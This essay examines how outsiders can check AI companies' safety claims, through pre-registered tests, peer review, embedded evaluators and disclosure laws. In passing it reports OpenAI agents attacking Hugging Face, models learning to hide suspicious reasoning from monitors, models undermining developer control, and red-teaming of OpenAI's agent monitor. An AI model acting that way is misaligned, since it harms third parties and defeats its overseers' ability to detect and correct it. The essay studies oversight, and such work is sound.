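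But routine tests are the easiest to register. A company that runs the same dangerous-capability test on every model could write the plan once, then file a short entry for each release with a new hash, new questions and any changes, which might take an afternoon. A company without time to write down what result would stop a release probably couldn't respond to that result in time.

Persuading companies to take part would be harder. Medical editors had power over drug companies because the companies wanted to publish in their journals, but an AI company can launch a model without a journal's approval. Organisations that run popular benchmarks have some of the same power, since they could list only scores from registered tests. That would help with the abilities that companies advertise. No company wants to rank highly for dangerous abilities, so the pressure to register those tests would have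 to come from governments or from promises in the companies' own safety policies.

### A bad test can still be registered

A more basic difference between drug trials and dangerous-capability tests is what the company hopes to find. A drug company hopes to find an effect, and a small or careless trial is likely to miss it, so the company has a reason to run the trial well. An AI company that wants to avoid stronger safeguards hopes to find no dangerous capability, and a careless test is likely to give it that result. Registration stops a company from choosing among its results, as companies could when they tested many variants on Chatbot Arena. But a company could still register a weak test, run it exactly as planned and truthfully report that the model did not show the capability.

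An entry for a safety test therefore has to specify how hard the testers will try, which a trial register does not require. It should also include a check that the test can detect the ability, such as an easier version of the task that the model should be able to do. If the model fails that too, the harness is probably broken or the model is refusing, and the main result means nothing.

### An example entry

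Suppose a company wants to claim that its next model cannot reliably break into small company networks without human help. It has decided that a true success rate of 10% or more would be dangerous. Its entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | The checkpoint intended for release, with safeguards off; hash added before the first attempt |
| Test material | 100 simulated networks built by an outside tester, which the company has not seen |
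| Set-up | Named harness and tools; maximum reasoning effort; up to 50 million tokens per attempt |
| Preparation | At least four weeks of work to improve the harness on separate practice networks |
| Primary measure | Share of networks on which the model gains administrator control |
| Attempts | One per network; all count unless the simulation crashes before the model's first command |
| Check on the test | The model must take over at least 18 of 20 much easier networks, or the result is void |
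| Pass mark | At most 4 successes in 100 |
| If the model passes | The company may release it with ordinary safeguards |
| If the model fails | The company adds stronger cybersecurity safeguards before release; any retest needs a new entry that links to this one |
| Testers and funding | The outside tester runs the test, and the company pays a fee fixed in advance |
| Opening date | The day of release or 12 months after filing, whichever comes first |

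The pass mark is below 10 because luck could make a dangerous model look safe. A model with a true success rate of 10% has about a 2.4% chance of succeeding four times or fewer in 100 independent attempts. A much weaker model, with a true rate of 2%, would pass about 95% of the time, so the rule would seldom require safeguards for a model that does not need them.

Those figures hold only if the company runs the test once. If it could repeat the test privately on 30 fresh sets of networks and publish the best result, the model with the 10% success rate would have about a 51% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.976³⁰). The fixed number of attempts and the rule on retests prevent this.

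Naming one primary measure in a registered plan would settle disputes like the one over OpenAI's analysis of its GPT-4 biology study, because readers could check whether the company chose its method before seeing the data.

In its February report, Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey after Claude Opus 4.6 scored above the limit on one test. With an entry like this one, the two rows on consequences would have committed the company beforehand to a particular response, such as a harder test, a survey with published questions or stronger safeguards.

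A company whose model succeeded five times could still argue, perhaps correctly, that the result was a fluke or that two of the networks were unrealistically easy. But it would have to argue publicly against a rule it had written itself, and readers could see that it hadn't raised the objection before the test.

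## Does publication in a peer-reviewed journal make a company's claim more reliable?

AI companies publish most of their claims on their own websites, where nobody else decides whether the evidence is good enough. They can also submit their work to a scientific journal for peer review. In peer review, the journal's editors send the paper to a few outside experts, who criticise it and advise on whether to publish it. The authors usually have to answer the criticisms and revise the paper before the journal publishes it.

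Reviewers are good at finding problems that are visible in the paper. They can ask why the authors chose a weak baseline, demand a missing setting, or object to a broad conclusion from a narrow test. Authors tend to comply because the editors can reject the paper. But reviewers are usually unpaid and seldom run the system, and they can't normally tell whether the authors discarded unfavourable runs. Peer-reviewed medical journals, for example, have published failed antidepressant trials as successes.

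### What reviewers got out of DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, with a preprint (a paper posted without peer review). The preprint reported that R1 rivalled an OpenAI model on mathematics and coding and had been cheap to train. *Nature* published a revised version of the preprint on 17 September. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review.

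In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek gave more technical details, including the kinds of training data it used and the model's safety. It also toned down language that made the model sound human. The supplementary material gave the cost of training R1 for the first time, the equivalent of $294,000. That figure covers only the step that turned an existing model, V3 Base, into R1. V3 Base had cost about $6 million, so the $294,000 is less than 5% of the total, but a Scientific American subheading said DeepSeek had made the model for $300,000. Reviewers can ask a company what a cost includes, but they cannot audit its accounts.

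DeepSeek did not publish its training data. This mattered because researchers at OpenAI reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models, which would have made R1 cheaper to develop. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. It acknowledged that V3 Base had been trained on text from the web, including any AI-written text there.

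One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, said he could not be completely sure that this was true. But he said other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested that DeepSeek's method could succeed without OpenAI's output. These attempts are better evidence than DeepSeek's written assurance, though they do not prove that it avoided the shortcut.

The missing data also makes it harder to judge how much of R1's ability came from the new training method. R1 learned largely by trial and error. The model makes, say, 15 guesses at a problem and is rewarded for each correct one, as Subbarao Kambhampati, another reviewer, explained in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*. If all 15 are wrong, it learns nothing from that problem. With a 1% chance of success per guess, this happens 86% of the time (0.99¹⁵), but with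 a 20% chance it happens less than 4% of the time. The method therefore needs a starting model that is already fairly good, and outsiders cannot tell how much of V3 Base's ability came from text written by other companies' models.

Kambhampati praised DeepSeek for opening its work to inspection but doubted some of its interpretation. DeepSeek had reported that an early version of R1 wrote words like "wait" more often as training progressed, and took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. Kambhampati objected that the training rewarded everything the model wrote before a correct answer, including dead ends, so the written steps may not show how it found the answer. He also argued that testing a model on a fixed set of problems cannot distinguish reasoning from memory. *Nature* published the paper with these questions unresolved, which is normal because reviewers can accept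 a paper without agreeing with all of it.

A critic also found fault with the safety additions, calling the tests limited and recommending independent audits in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?*, published on a site run by *Nature*'s publisher.

Readers can follow some of these arguments because the exchanges with the reviewers were published with the paper. Slashdot's *Nature Journal Mandates Public Peer Review For All New Research Papers* (June 2025) reported that the journal would do this for all new research papers. For a company's claim, these exchanges can be as useful as the paper, because they show which questions the company answered with evidence and which with a promise.

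### A chip-design method that outsiders could not repeat

*Nature* published a much more disputed company paper in 2021. A computer chip contains large blocks, such as memory, and designers have to arrange them so that the chip runs fast and uses little power. Google's researchers reported that their AI method, later named AlphaChip, could produce layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human experts on all the main measures.

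In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) argued that the researchers had withheld most of the inputs and some critical steps needed to reproduce their results. He cited two evaluations in which the method did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and applies a gradually stricter test for keeping them.

Another team at Google did one of these evaluations in 2022. It concluded that well-implemented annealing beat the *Nature* method, but it used different test chips and measures, according to *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which first appeared in 2023 and has since been revised. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, did the other evaluation and made their data, scripts and results public.

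Andrew Kahng, a chip design expert and one of the San Diego researchers, had reviewed Google's paper for *Nature* and written a commentary in the journal praising it. He retracted the commentary after the attempts to repeat the work revealed problems that had not emerged in his review.

Google disputed the San Diego results, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*. It objected that the researchers had used much less computing power and had skipped pre-training, in which the method is trained on other chips before it attempts a new one. This is a serious objection, since a method designed to improve with training will look worse without it. But Google was partly responsible, because it did not release a pre-trained version until September 2024, when Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip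 design* announced it, and outsiders could not train the method on Google's confidential chip designs.

In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Google's researchers also complained that Markov had relied on papers that were not peer-reviewed. That is a weak reason to dismiss the San Diego work, because anyone could inspect its data and scripts, whereas the peer-reviewed paper had left out important inputs. Google's objection to Markov's conflict of interest was stronger, since he worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software.

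Google's best evidence is that it uses the method. *That Chip Has Sailed* reports that three generations of Google's AI chips include AlphaChip layouts, and that with each generation AlphaChip laid out a larger share of the blocks and beat human experts by a wider margin. Google would be unlikely to keep risking expensive chips on bad layouts. But the figures come from Google, and they compare the method with people, so they do not refute Markov's objection that annealing or commercial software would have done better.

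*Nature* did not warn readers until September 2023, more than two years after publication, when it added a note saying that the performance claims had been called into question and that the editors were investigating. A year later it removed the note and published an addendum by Google's researchers. Google said the journal had "found entirely in our favor". But Wikipedia's article *AlphaChip (controversy)* describes the addendum as disclosing, for the first time, that the study had used coordinate data from commercial design software. Google's results may therefore be partly due to the kind of software that critics say outperforms Google's method.

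The dispute remains unsettled. Markov told Communications of the ACM that some of the paper's flaws remained even after the addendum and the release of the pre-trained version, and that AlphaChip was slower than annealing and no better. A convincing comparison would pre-train AlphaChip, then test every method on the same chips with the same computing time. Outsiders can run such a comparison on public designs, but not on the confidential designs of Google's own chips. Readers in 2021 could reasonably have believed that AlphaChip worked inside Google, but they had little reason to conclude that it was better than existing alternatives.

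### AlphaFold 3 without its code

In May 2024 *Nature* published another Google paper that outsiders could not reproduce, this time with the editors' open approval. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the shapes that proteins form with other molecules, including possible drugs. *Nature* normally expects authors to share the code that readers need to check a result. The researchers instead supplied pseudocode (a description of the program's steps that a computer cannot run) and a website where scientists could make a small number of predictions a day.

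Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter that said the website's limits prevented them from testing the paper's broad claims, and that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. Roland Dunbrack, who had reviewed the paper, said he had repeatedly asked for the code and had not received it.

*Nature*'s editors defended their decision in an editorial, arguing that private companies fund most of the world's research and leave much of it unpublished, so journals should work with companies to bring more of it into peer review. The editors also said that the journal's policy allowed exceptions and that they weighed matters such as biosecurity when granting them. Google DeepMind released the code in November 2024 for non-commercial use and gave academic researchers the weights on request. By then, other groups had begun to build similar models from the published description.

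The editors were right that a paper without code is more useful than no paper. Scientists could also use the website to check some of AlphaFold 3's predictions against structures measured in a laboratory, which put them in a better position than chip designers had been in 2021. But Isomorphic Labs develops drugs, so it had a commercial reason to keep the program from competitors. If a journal relaxes its rules to attract companies, readers can no longer assume that a company's paper has met the usual standard and have to check what the company shared.

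### Microsoft's diagnosis system before and after

Microsoft's study of its MAI-DxO system has an early version and a journal version, which can be compared. The system prompts a language model to act as a panel of doctors who discuss a case, ask questions and order tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. *Science* published a later version on 22 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) summarises the new results.

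| Diagnostic accuracy | 2025 preprint | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO on difficult cases | 80%, or 85.5% in its most accurate version | 83% |
| Doctors without reference materials | 20% | 22% |
| Doctors with textbooks and online references | Not tested | 36% |
| MAI-DxO on more typical emergency cases | Not tested | 80% |
| Doctors on more typical emergency cases | Not tested | 47% |

The preprint's comparison was unfair to the doctors. Microsoft recruited 21 general practitioners and hospital generalists and told them not to use search engines, chatbots or medical websites. Nori and colleagues had a good reason for this rule, because the doctors could have found the answers to these published cases online. But doctors normally look things up, and few would diagnose a very rare disease from memory.

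The doctors also saw only the 56 newest cases, while the headline figures for the AI covered all 304. AI systems tended to do slightly better on those 56, so this mismatch did not help Microsoft.

When doctors could use references, the AI's advantage fell from four times their accuracy to 2.3 times, and on the emergency cases it was 1.7 times. The lead is still very large, but a hospital manager deciding what to buy would learn more from these figures than from the original one. Journalists could still choose which comparison to report. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) called the system more than twice as accurate as general physicians. Park's report for the Korean site iNews24 (2026) put "3.7 times" in its subheading, a figure from the comparison with doctors who had no references.

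Peer review may not have caused these improvements. Nori and colleagues had already acknowledged in the preprint that the ban on references was unrealistic and that they had not tested everyday cases. The reviewers may have insisted on the new comparisons, or Microsoft may have planned them anyway.

The study still had weaknesses. It compared the AI with individual generalists, although specialists or teams would usually handle such difficult cases. It was also a simulation, in which a language model with access to the case file answered the questions. In the preprint, that model invented plausible results for any test that the original doctors had not ordered. Microsoft plans to study real patients at a hospital in Boston.

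Microsoft also used OpenAI's o3 to mark the diagnoses in the preprint, including those of a system that ran on o3. A reviewer might reasonably worry that o3 would favour its own answers. Microsoft's in-house doctors checked 112 of o3's verdicts and disagreed with only five, four of which were too strict. That is reassuring, though a check by doctors from outside the company would have been more convincing.

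In the preprint, o3 alone scored 78.6% with a simple prompt, and Microsoft's standard system raised this to 81.9%, a gain that was not statistically significant. The system more clearly lowered the average cost of testing, from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. It helped weaker models more. By October 2026 the best results came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and Sizov, reporting on the study for InternetUA (2026), notes that stronger models again accounted for much of the improvement. A hospital could probably get most of the accuracy from a good general model alone. According to Park, Microsoft will share its evaluation code and its method of estimating costs with researchers, who could then check this on newer models.

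### Slow journals and fast models

The R1 paper took about eight months to go from preprint to *Nature*, and by then people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from one website. The MAI-DxO paper took about sixteen months to reach *Science*, where it appeared seven weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Another *Science* study, which epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarised in May, tested OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024. By then, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* had already described GPT-5.5 as newly released.

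A published test of o1, like a test of an early checkpoint, is much better evidence that newer models have an ability than that they lack one. Journals are therefore a poor place to establish that a model lacks an ability, which is the kind of claim companies use to justify a release. A company that waited eight months for reviewers would fall behind its competitors, and if it released the model first, their objections would come too late.

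Journals are better suited to claims that stay useful after a model is obsolete. R1's training method is a good example, because other laboratories could try it on their own models, and many did. A careful comparison of doctors with and without references is another, since the doctors' scores will still be useful when the next model comes out. Mathematical results also last, although a machine-checked proof can establish that a theorem is correct long before a journal does.

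Reviewers could also help with fast-moving safety claims by examining the test instead of the result. Suppose experts spent six months reviewing a test of whether models can help a novice make a biological weapon. They could question the scoring, the effort required of the testers and the score that would trigger stronger safeguards. Companies could then run the approved test on each new model in days. The review would remain useful until models became good enough to pass the test or somebody found a flaw in it. But somebody else would have to check that a company had followed the method, because the reviewers would not be there when it ran the test.

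## What can outside evaluators with inside access establish?

Journal reviewers see a company's evidence only after the company has run its tests and decided what to include. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access similar to an employee's, can examine the records behind that evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI announced such arrangements in autumn 2026. The value of these arrangements depends on what the evaluators are allowed to see and what they are allowed to disclose publicly.

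| Access | What an evaluator can check | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | What customers get, and whether users can defeat the safeguards | Which checkpoint answered, and what it could do without safeguards |
| Early access to a model | Dangerous abilities before release | How the company trained the model and uses it internally |
| Internal documents and data | Whether the company's published argument fits its own records | Records that the company did not hand over |
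| A desk inside the company | How training, testing and monitoring work in practice | Whatever the contract excludes |

Most outside testing has been at the first two levels. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint shortly before release is not enough. By then the company may have been using the model internally for a long time, and a model that worked against its developer could already have done damage. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testing the model does not reveal those. Apollo's main example is an incident in summer 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. According to Apollo, the problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final checkpoint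 could not have caught it. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about procedures is hard to dispute.

METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk shows what internal information can add. METR asked whether Anthropic had put pressure on its models' written reasoning during training. This matters because a model penalised for writing down suspicious thoughts may learn to leave them out without changing its behaviour. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Outsiders with only the model would probably not have found this mistake.

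The same review also shows the limits of relying on information a company provides. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's official answers, to see whether their accounts matched, but it had completed only one such interview by the time it published. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer model.

Outside evaluators with inside access can test a company's defences directly. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified the repairs.

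### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the fullest published example of inside access, METR's assessment of how much faster Anthropic's research had become by October 2026. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and staff use of AI.

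Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself. It relied on Anthropic's records and on researchers who could explain them, so its conclusions can be no more reliable than those records.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wrote that a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. AP (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That claim is broader than what METR measured, because success on tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers may not carry over to open-ended work.

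The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval understates the uncertainty because it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models or the assumptions needed to combine the benchmarks. With other reasonable choices, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later increase.

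When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR gave two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later acceleration look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 could understate its progress. The difference matters because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling as an early warning, and 1.9 is close to that threshold while 1.4 is well short of it.

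Inside access did help METR judge whether the recent gains were a single jump or a lasting acceleration. The released models alone were consistent with a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old pace. METR also had scores for models that Anthropic never released, and the dates on which most employees could start using them. These made a lasting acceleration look more likely. According to Mowshowitz, adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to 1.9.

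METR also roughly guessed that 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace had doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors unrelated to AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

The interviews gave mixed evidence. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Under the formula Redwood used for Anthropic's earlier productivity survey, a real twelvefold increase in the speed of labour would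 make progress almost three times as fast, so either staff overestimated their speedup or the formula overstates its effect on progress. The 80% is therefore an informed judgement on a question about which Anthropic's own staff disagreed.

### What Anthropic removed

The benchmark analysis supports some acceleration but leaves its size very uncertain. METR's conclusion also rested on evidence that readers cannot see. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that it had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A table in the assessment lists the kinds of material removed, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and of bottlenecks that might slow research.

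Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible, because a competitor that learned which methods had worked, or where Anthropic was stuck, could save months of research. Publishing the full study could therefore have sped up AI progress that was already dangerously fast. But Anthropic decides for itself what is too sensitive to publish, and it could give the same reason for withholding information that is merely embarrassing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

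In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to say publicly whether its redactions to the sabotage report were justified. METR saw both the redacted and unredacted versions and found the redactions reasonable on balance. It also recommended that Anthropic summarise the redacted information on how Claude Opus 4 differed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and from Opus 4.1. Anthropic added a description of what it had shared with METR. In 2026, METR reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

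METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR both to have reported the evidence honestly and to have interpreted it well, because equally honest experts might have reached a different number.

However, Anthropic could not hide that it had made redactions, because METR had the right to disclose them and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know that the published benchmark analysis is only part of the case, whereas they could not have known that a company had left a drug trial unpublished.

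### From a veto to a right to redact

The terms on which evaluators publish have changed quickly.

| Agreement | The company's control over publication | What the evaluator may tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Anthropic, spring 2026 | Can veto the whole review or redact parts of it | That a review is under way, and whether Anthropic redacted anything |
| METR and Anthropic, autumn 2026 | No veto; can redact non-public information | Whether the findings depend on redacted material |
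| Apollo and OpenAI, November 2026 | Can request redactions of confidential information | How redactions and refusals limit the conclusions |
| Transluce and OpenAI, November 2026 | Can request redactions; bars results on internal-only models | What access OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected the conclusions |

Anthropic never used its veto in the spring. METR said that the process was still a pilot and that it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. Because METR could say throughout that it was reviewing the report, outsiders would have noticed if the review had never appeared. This offered some of the protection of a trial register, but outsiders still would not have known what a vetoed review said.

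The arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October no longer included the veto. Akinai (2026), writing for the Japanese site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reports that six METR staff received company hardware, workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment team. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

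Anthropic made a real concession by giving up its veto, because METR can now publish a conclusion that Anthropic dislikes. But almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so the right to redact non-public information can still cover most of the evidence, as it did in November.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information and delay publication. A delay is sensible if a report describes a security flaw that OpenAI has not fixed. But if the delay lasts until after a model's release, the public learns of the problem too late to influence the decision to release it.

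Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms under which the nonprofit research laboratory will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Its staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' unedited reasoning and records of earlier tests. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides on any request for more access. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

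The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most important restriction. METR's work at Anthropic depended on scores from unreleased models, so METR could not have published its 1.9 estimate under Transluce's terms. The board committee will see everything, but the public will learn only about models OpenAI has already released.

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, which forbid OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This protection is useful but may be hard to enforce when an unfavourable finding is also confidential.

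Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents an employee's misunderstanding from appearing as a finding. It gives OpenAI some control over what its staff can reveal, although Apollo may say when the company has declined to confirm something.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the November agreements fell well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before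 any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Conversations with staff matter because an evaluator can request only records it knows about, and employees can tell it what it has missed. But a narrow assignment can produce good evidence. METR will choose its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage in which a model learns from rewards) and search for bad behaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed. Any it finds will be evidence whether or not METR could read the company's Slack messages.

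### Evaluators have interests too

Anthropic says that its evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard fairly well. It took no payment for the October assessment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens (credit for using its models), which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR says on its website that it also uses tokens from AI companies for general research and engineering. It could probably manage without these gifts, since it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

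METR depends on access that only the companies can provide, and it has acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access. An evaluator in that position could be biased without falsifying anything. It could drop a request that might annoy the company, or describe a serious problem as minor, and readers would never find out.

Anthropic also withdrew from part of the October assessment before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR had planned to use that part to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR disclosed the withdrawal, so readers know that the question remains open, but METR could not insist on an answer.

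People also move between these organisations. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Such rules can reduce conflicts of interest but can't remove them, because leading AI companies most want to hire the same few people who are qualified to examine them.

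Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, has closer ties to OpenAI, the company it is assessing. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Its assessment is meant mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The assessment may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it resembles ordinary contract work, so it deserves less weight as an outside check.

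Evaluators can also gain from alarming results. METR raised part of its money to track whether AI is starting to improve itself, and evidence of rapid acceleration makes that work look more urgent. I would not assume that METR's dependence on Anthropic pushed its estimate down, because it had reasons to estimate high as well as low. METR has at least shown it will contradict Anthropic in public, by objecting to the August claim that the acceleration was below a factor of two.

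The arrangements have not yet been tested in the hardest case, where an embedded evaluator concludes that the risk is high and a release is days away. In its reviews of Anthropic's arguments about sabotage and automated research, METR criticised the reasoning but agreed each time that the risk of catastrophe was low. Nobody knows how a company would use its redaction rights if the evaluator disagreed.

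### When access becomes evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) mainly argues that giving evaluators access does not by itself produce evidence. An evaluator can spend months inside a company and still give the public only an opinion to examine. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

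Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify. She wanted evaluators to investigate the underlying questions themselves and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists with no stake in faster progress could draw their own conclusions. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

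Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. Her example was METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, whose report described the methods but not the exact prompts or code. She thought a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as she could. The same isn't true of the Anthropic assessment that METR published six weeks later.

Her standard is right for most tests, but it conflicts with deep access. Companies open their most sensitive records partly because they can control what becomes public, and an evaluator that insisted on publishing everything would probably see much less. Anthropic could give the same records to a second qualified evaluator that had not seen METR's estimate. Readers would then learn whether the conclusion depended on who did the analysis, without seeing any confidential material.

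Several organisations have proposed minimum conditions for this work. Apollo Research wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also treats Apollo's right to explain its working conditions and limitations publicly as essential. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions, which Transluce will use to document the terms of its OpenAI pilot.

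METR's 2025 checklist is a more specific starting point. It asked Anthropic to confirm, among other things, that METR could see the model's unedited reasoning, that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability, and that METR's access was good enough to get close to the best performance seen inside the company. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was false could object. But METR could not publish the answers, or even say which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed. A minimum standard should require the company to let the evaluator name the assumptions the company could not confirm.

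## What must companies disclose by law, and who can punish a misleading claim?

Embedded evaluators see only what their contracts allow, and companies can decline to renew those contracts. Four laws, however, require the largest developers to disclose some information about their safety tests.

| Law | Who is covered | What the public gets | What only the authority gets | Start | Maximum penalty |
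|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | A summary of the model report | The full model report | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | A safety framework and a summary of risk assessments | Summaries of risks from internal use | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
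| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | As in California | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. The state laws focus on "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's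 control.

### The European model report

The AI Act makes companies publish very little. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists one item about the model that every provider must publish: a summary of its training content. The detailed rules on reporting tests are in the Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators presume signatories comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign have to find another way to show that they comply.

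A signatory sends a model report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, by the time it puts a model on the market. According to the Code's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. It must also describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and compare scores across model versions, across test settings and, where possible, with human baselines. A company that tested five checkpoints on biological weapons and reported only the least alarming score would break this commitment.

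The company must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random samples are better evidence than examples the company picks, but five may miss a fault. If a faulty harness had ruined 10% of the attempts, five samples would include a ruined one only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and thirty would include a ruined one 96% of the time.

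The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. The public gets a summary with "high-level descriptions" of the results, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. European customers therefore usually can't judge the quality of a test, though the regulator may be able to.
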